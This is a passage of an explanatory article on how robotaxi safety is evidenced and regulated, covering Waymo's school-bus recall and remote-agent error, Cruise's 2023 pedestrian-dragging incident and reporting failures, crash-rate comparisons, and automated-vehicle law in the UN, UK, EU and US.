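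Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, which it had already updated. It attributed 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The district had documented 19 incidents by 20 November, so some of those incidents may have had other causes.

### What the remote worker answered

One later incident had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

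The November update was meant to stop cars from moving off to clear the way for a bus. This car had stopped and requested help from an agent, and it moved after the agent gave a wrong answer. In its preliminary account, the NTSB did not say why the agent was wrong. The agent may have had a poor view or been misled by other traffic. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and a fifth followed the Waymo car.

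If the car had displayed "Continuing because the bus has no active signals", the explanation would have accurately reported the information the car acted on, but that information was wrong. Investigators needed the bus's video and a record of the conversation with the agent to find the error.

Errors like this can also limit what a software fix achieves. Suppose cars ask for help at one stopped bus in 20, and agents answer wrongly one time in 100. If the cars always follow the answer, they will illegally pass one bus in 2,000, even if the software handles every other bus correctly.

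### Did the fix work?

In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each possible violation, from at least 30 seconds before it to at least 30 seconds after. It also asked for the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users and any video of remote staff. Waymo had to add "a brief explanation" of the system's decisions, with further material if the video did not make them clear. NHTSA could then check the explanations against the records.

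On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

This shows that the update did not end the illegal passes, though it may have made them less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the query came about 50 weeks later. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost three-quarters. School holidays and changes in mileage would also affect the comparison.

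The best measure would be illegal passes per stopped school bus encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered one, but hasn't published a rate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo responded to the new query by saying it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it. A car that illegally passed one stopped bus in 1,000, on average, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of illegally passing none in 3,000 encounters.

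### A clear recording and an incomplete account

Records are less useful if the company that holds them tells regulators only part of what happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

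Engineers later found that the car had dragged the pedestrian because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that the pedestrian was underneath. The dragging was visible on video, so regulators didn't need to understand the neural networks to know that it had happened.

Cruise's early public account and its written crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Lawyers hired by Cruise later reported that staff had planned to show officials the full video in meetings and rely on it, rather than explain what happened themselves. Connection problems interrupted some showings, and nobody pointed out the dragging.

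In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service that December. A more readable driving model might have helped engineers find the fault sooner, but it would not have made Cruise's reports complete.

In the school-bus letter, NHTSA asked that video of any crash continue until the car had come to a stable stop and include anything relevant to safety after the first contact. Such a recording would have shown the dragging.

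### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

The most recent independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The comparison covered about 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human-driven miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

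The researchers could not compare crash counts directly, because robotaxi companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Instead, they read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving various companies' cars met this standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars operating without a driver.

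Sixty-four crashes are enough to show a large overall difference but too few for firm conclusions about each city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third comparison, based on insurance claims.

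| | IIHS | Waymo | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 25.3 million |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas and years | Human-driven passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways | Human-driven vehicles in general |
| Main results | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |
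| Main limits | Relies on judgments about crash descriptions; few crashes in some cities | The company chose the methods; reporting differs between robotaxis and people | Fewer miles; a claim is not the same as a crash |

The claims study also compared Waymo with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo's property-damage claims were still 86 per cent lower and its injury claims 90 per cent lower, so the older cars many people drive don't fully explain the difference.

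Waymo's figures depend partly on an adjustment for injury crashes that human drivers never report, assumed to be 32 per cent of the total. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower, instead of 82 per cent.

The figure for serious injuries is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo leaves a crash out of this count if it can't obtain the police report in time, so the count could rise.

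### Problems with the crash reports

Federal crash reports include a description written by the company. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read these descriptions and compared its answers with other fields in the same reports. The model classified 18 per cent of the crashes where an airbag had opened as ones in which nobody would have called the police, because the description didn't mention the airbag. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck something, but the model identified only 7 of these. Some of those errors may come from the model rather than the descriptions, but researchers clearly need to check descriptions against recorded data.

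Jang also found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty car, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 80 crashes with passengers, and cars may take different routes when carrying passengers than when empty. Having fewer people in danger benefits the public, but a passenger can infer little from it about her own risk.

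Companies must report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies' robotaxis, which use different software and sensors. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow.

### What a good average leaves out

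When CBS News asked Waymo about the school-bus investigation, the company pointed to its overall safety record and a fivefold reduction in injury crashes. Those claims could be accurate and still be almost no help in judging how its cars behave around school buses, because most illegal passes hurt nobody and so never appear in crash statistics.

Suppose Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally pass every one, and injure a child in one pass in 1,000. Over 271.3 million miles, there would be about 27,000 illegal passes and 27 injured children. Waymo's own rates imply about 182 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 1,023 for human drivers. Even with all 27 injuries added to its total, Waymo would have 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

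Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as five did in Austin that January morning. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The comparison helps show how much danger the cars add, but it isn't a defence to a traffic offence. It also doesn't account for how a faulty update can give thousands of cars the same fault within weeks, while a person's bad habit is limited to that driver.

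Floods raise a similar problem, because millions of miles on dry streets provide little evidence about how a car handles floods. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its fifth-generation software because it could allow a car to drive onto a flooded road, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). When a storm comes, many cars with the same fault may encounter flooded roads on the same evening.

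A passenger who wants to know how an automated car handles floods needs evidence about flooding, such as test results, the rules for suspending service and what happened in earlier storms. A safety case can combine this evidence before enough cars have been through a flood to produce useful statistics, but it must identify flooding as a hazard and include a convincing test of whether the car can recognise deep water.

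### What the law requires in December 2026

The United Nations rules focus on evidence from the manufacturer. Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping and has been in force since 2021, requires the car to record events such as when the system was switched on and when it asked the driver to take over. The global rules for automated driving systems adopted in June 2026 go further by requiring a manufacturer to present a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management, pass road and track tests, and keep monitoring its vehicles once they are in use. Under the usual UN timetable, a regulation adopted in June takes effect the following January. The UN rules give passengers no right to an explanation of a particular decision, and they leave liability to national law.

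In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles would be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how an approved vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drove while the system was in control, but can still be responsible for things like insurance. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator has duties too. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

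The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, leaves vehicles that need type approval (official permission to sell a model) mainly to vehicle law. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on record-keeping and transparency. The Act's right to an explanation covers other uses, such as decisions about credit or jobs, so it does not give that right to someone hit by a robotaxi. Separate EU rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles require safety evidence, recorded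 data and reports on vehicles in service.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and a defect is likely. An unreadable driving model could therefore weaken the manufacturer's defence in court, even though the law doesn't require the model to be readable.

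The US government does not approve automated vehicles before they are sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and have to recall them if they find a safety defect. A federal order also requires companies to report certain crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The order does not require companies to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, although NHTSA can ask for records and explanations once it opens an investigation.

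State law largely determines who is legally responsible for a driverless car in the US. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, so Waymo received the Austin citations. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Injured people can sue the company, and juries may have to divide fault, as one did in the Tesla case. Companies are likely to bear more of the fault when there is no driver in the car.

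| Rules | Must anyone explain a decision? | Data required | Evidence of performance | Who answers when the system drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | No right for passengers | Event records and reports on vehicles in use | Safety case, audit and tests | National law decides |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Inspectors can require information | Safety information and incident data | Standard of a careful and competent driver | Authorised company or licensed operator; the insurer pays victims first |
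| EU AI Act and vehicle law | No right for passengers under the AI Act | Recorded data and in-service reports, under vehicle law | Safety assessment and tests, under vehicle law | National traffic law; manufacturers for defective products |
| US federal rules | Companies must answer NHTSA's questions in an investigation | Reports of certain crashes, but not miles | No approval before sale; manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Manufacturer for recalls; state law for traffic offences and most injury claims |
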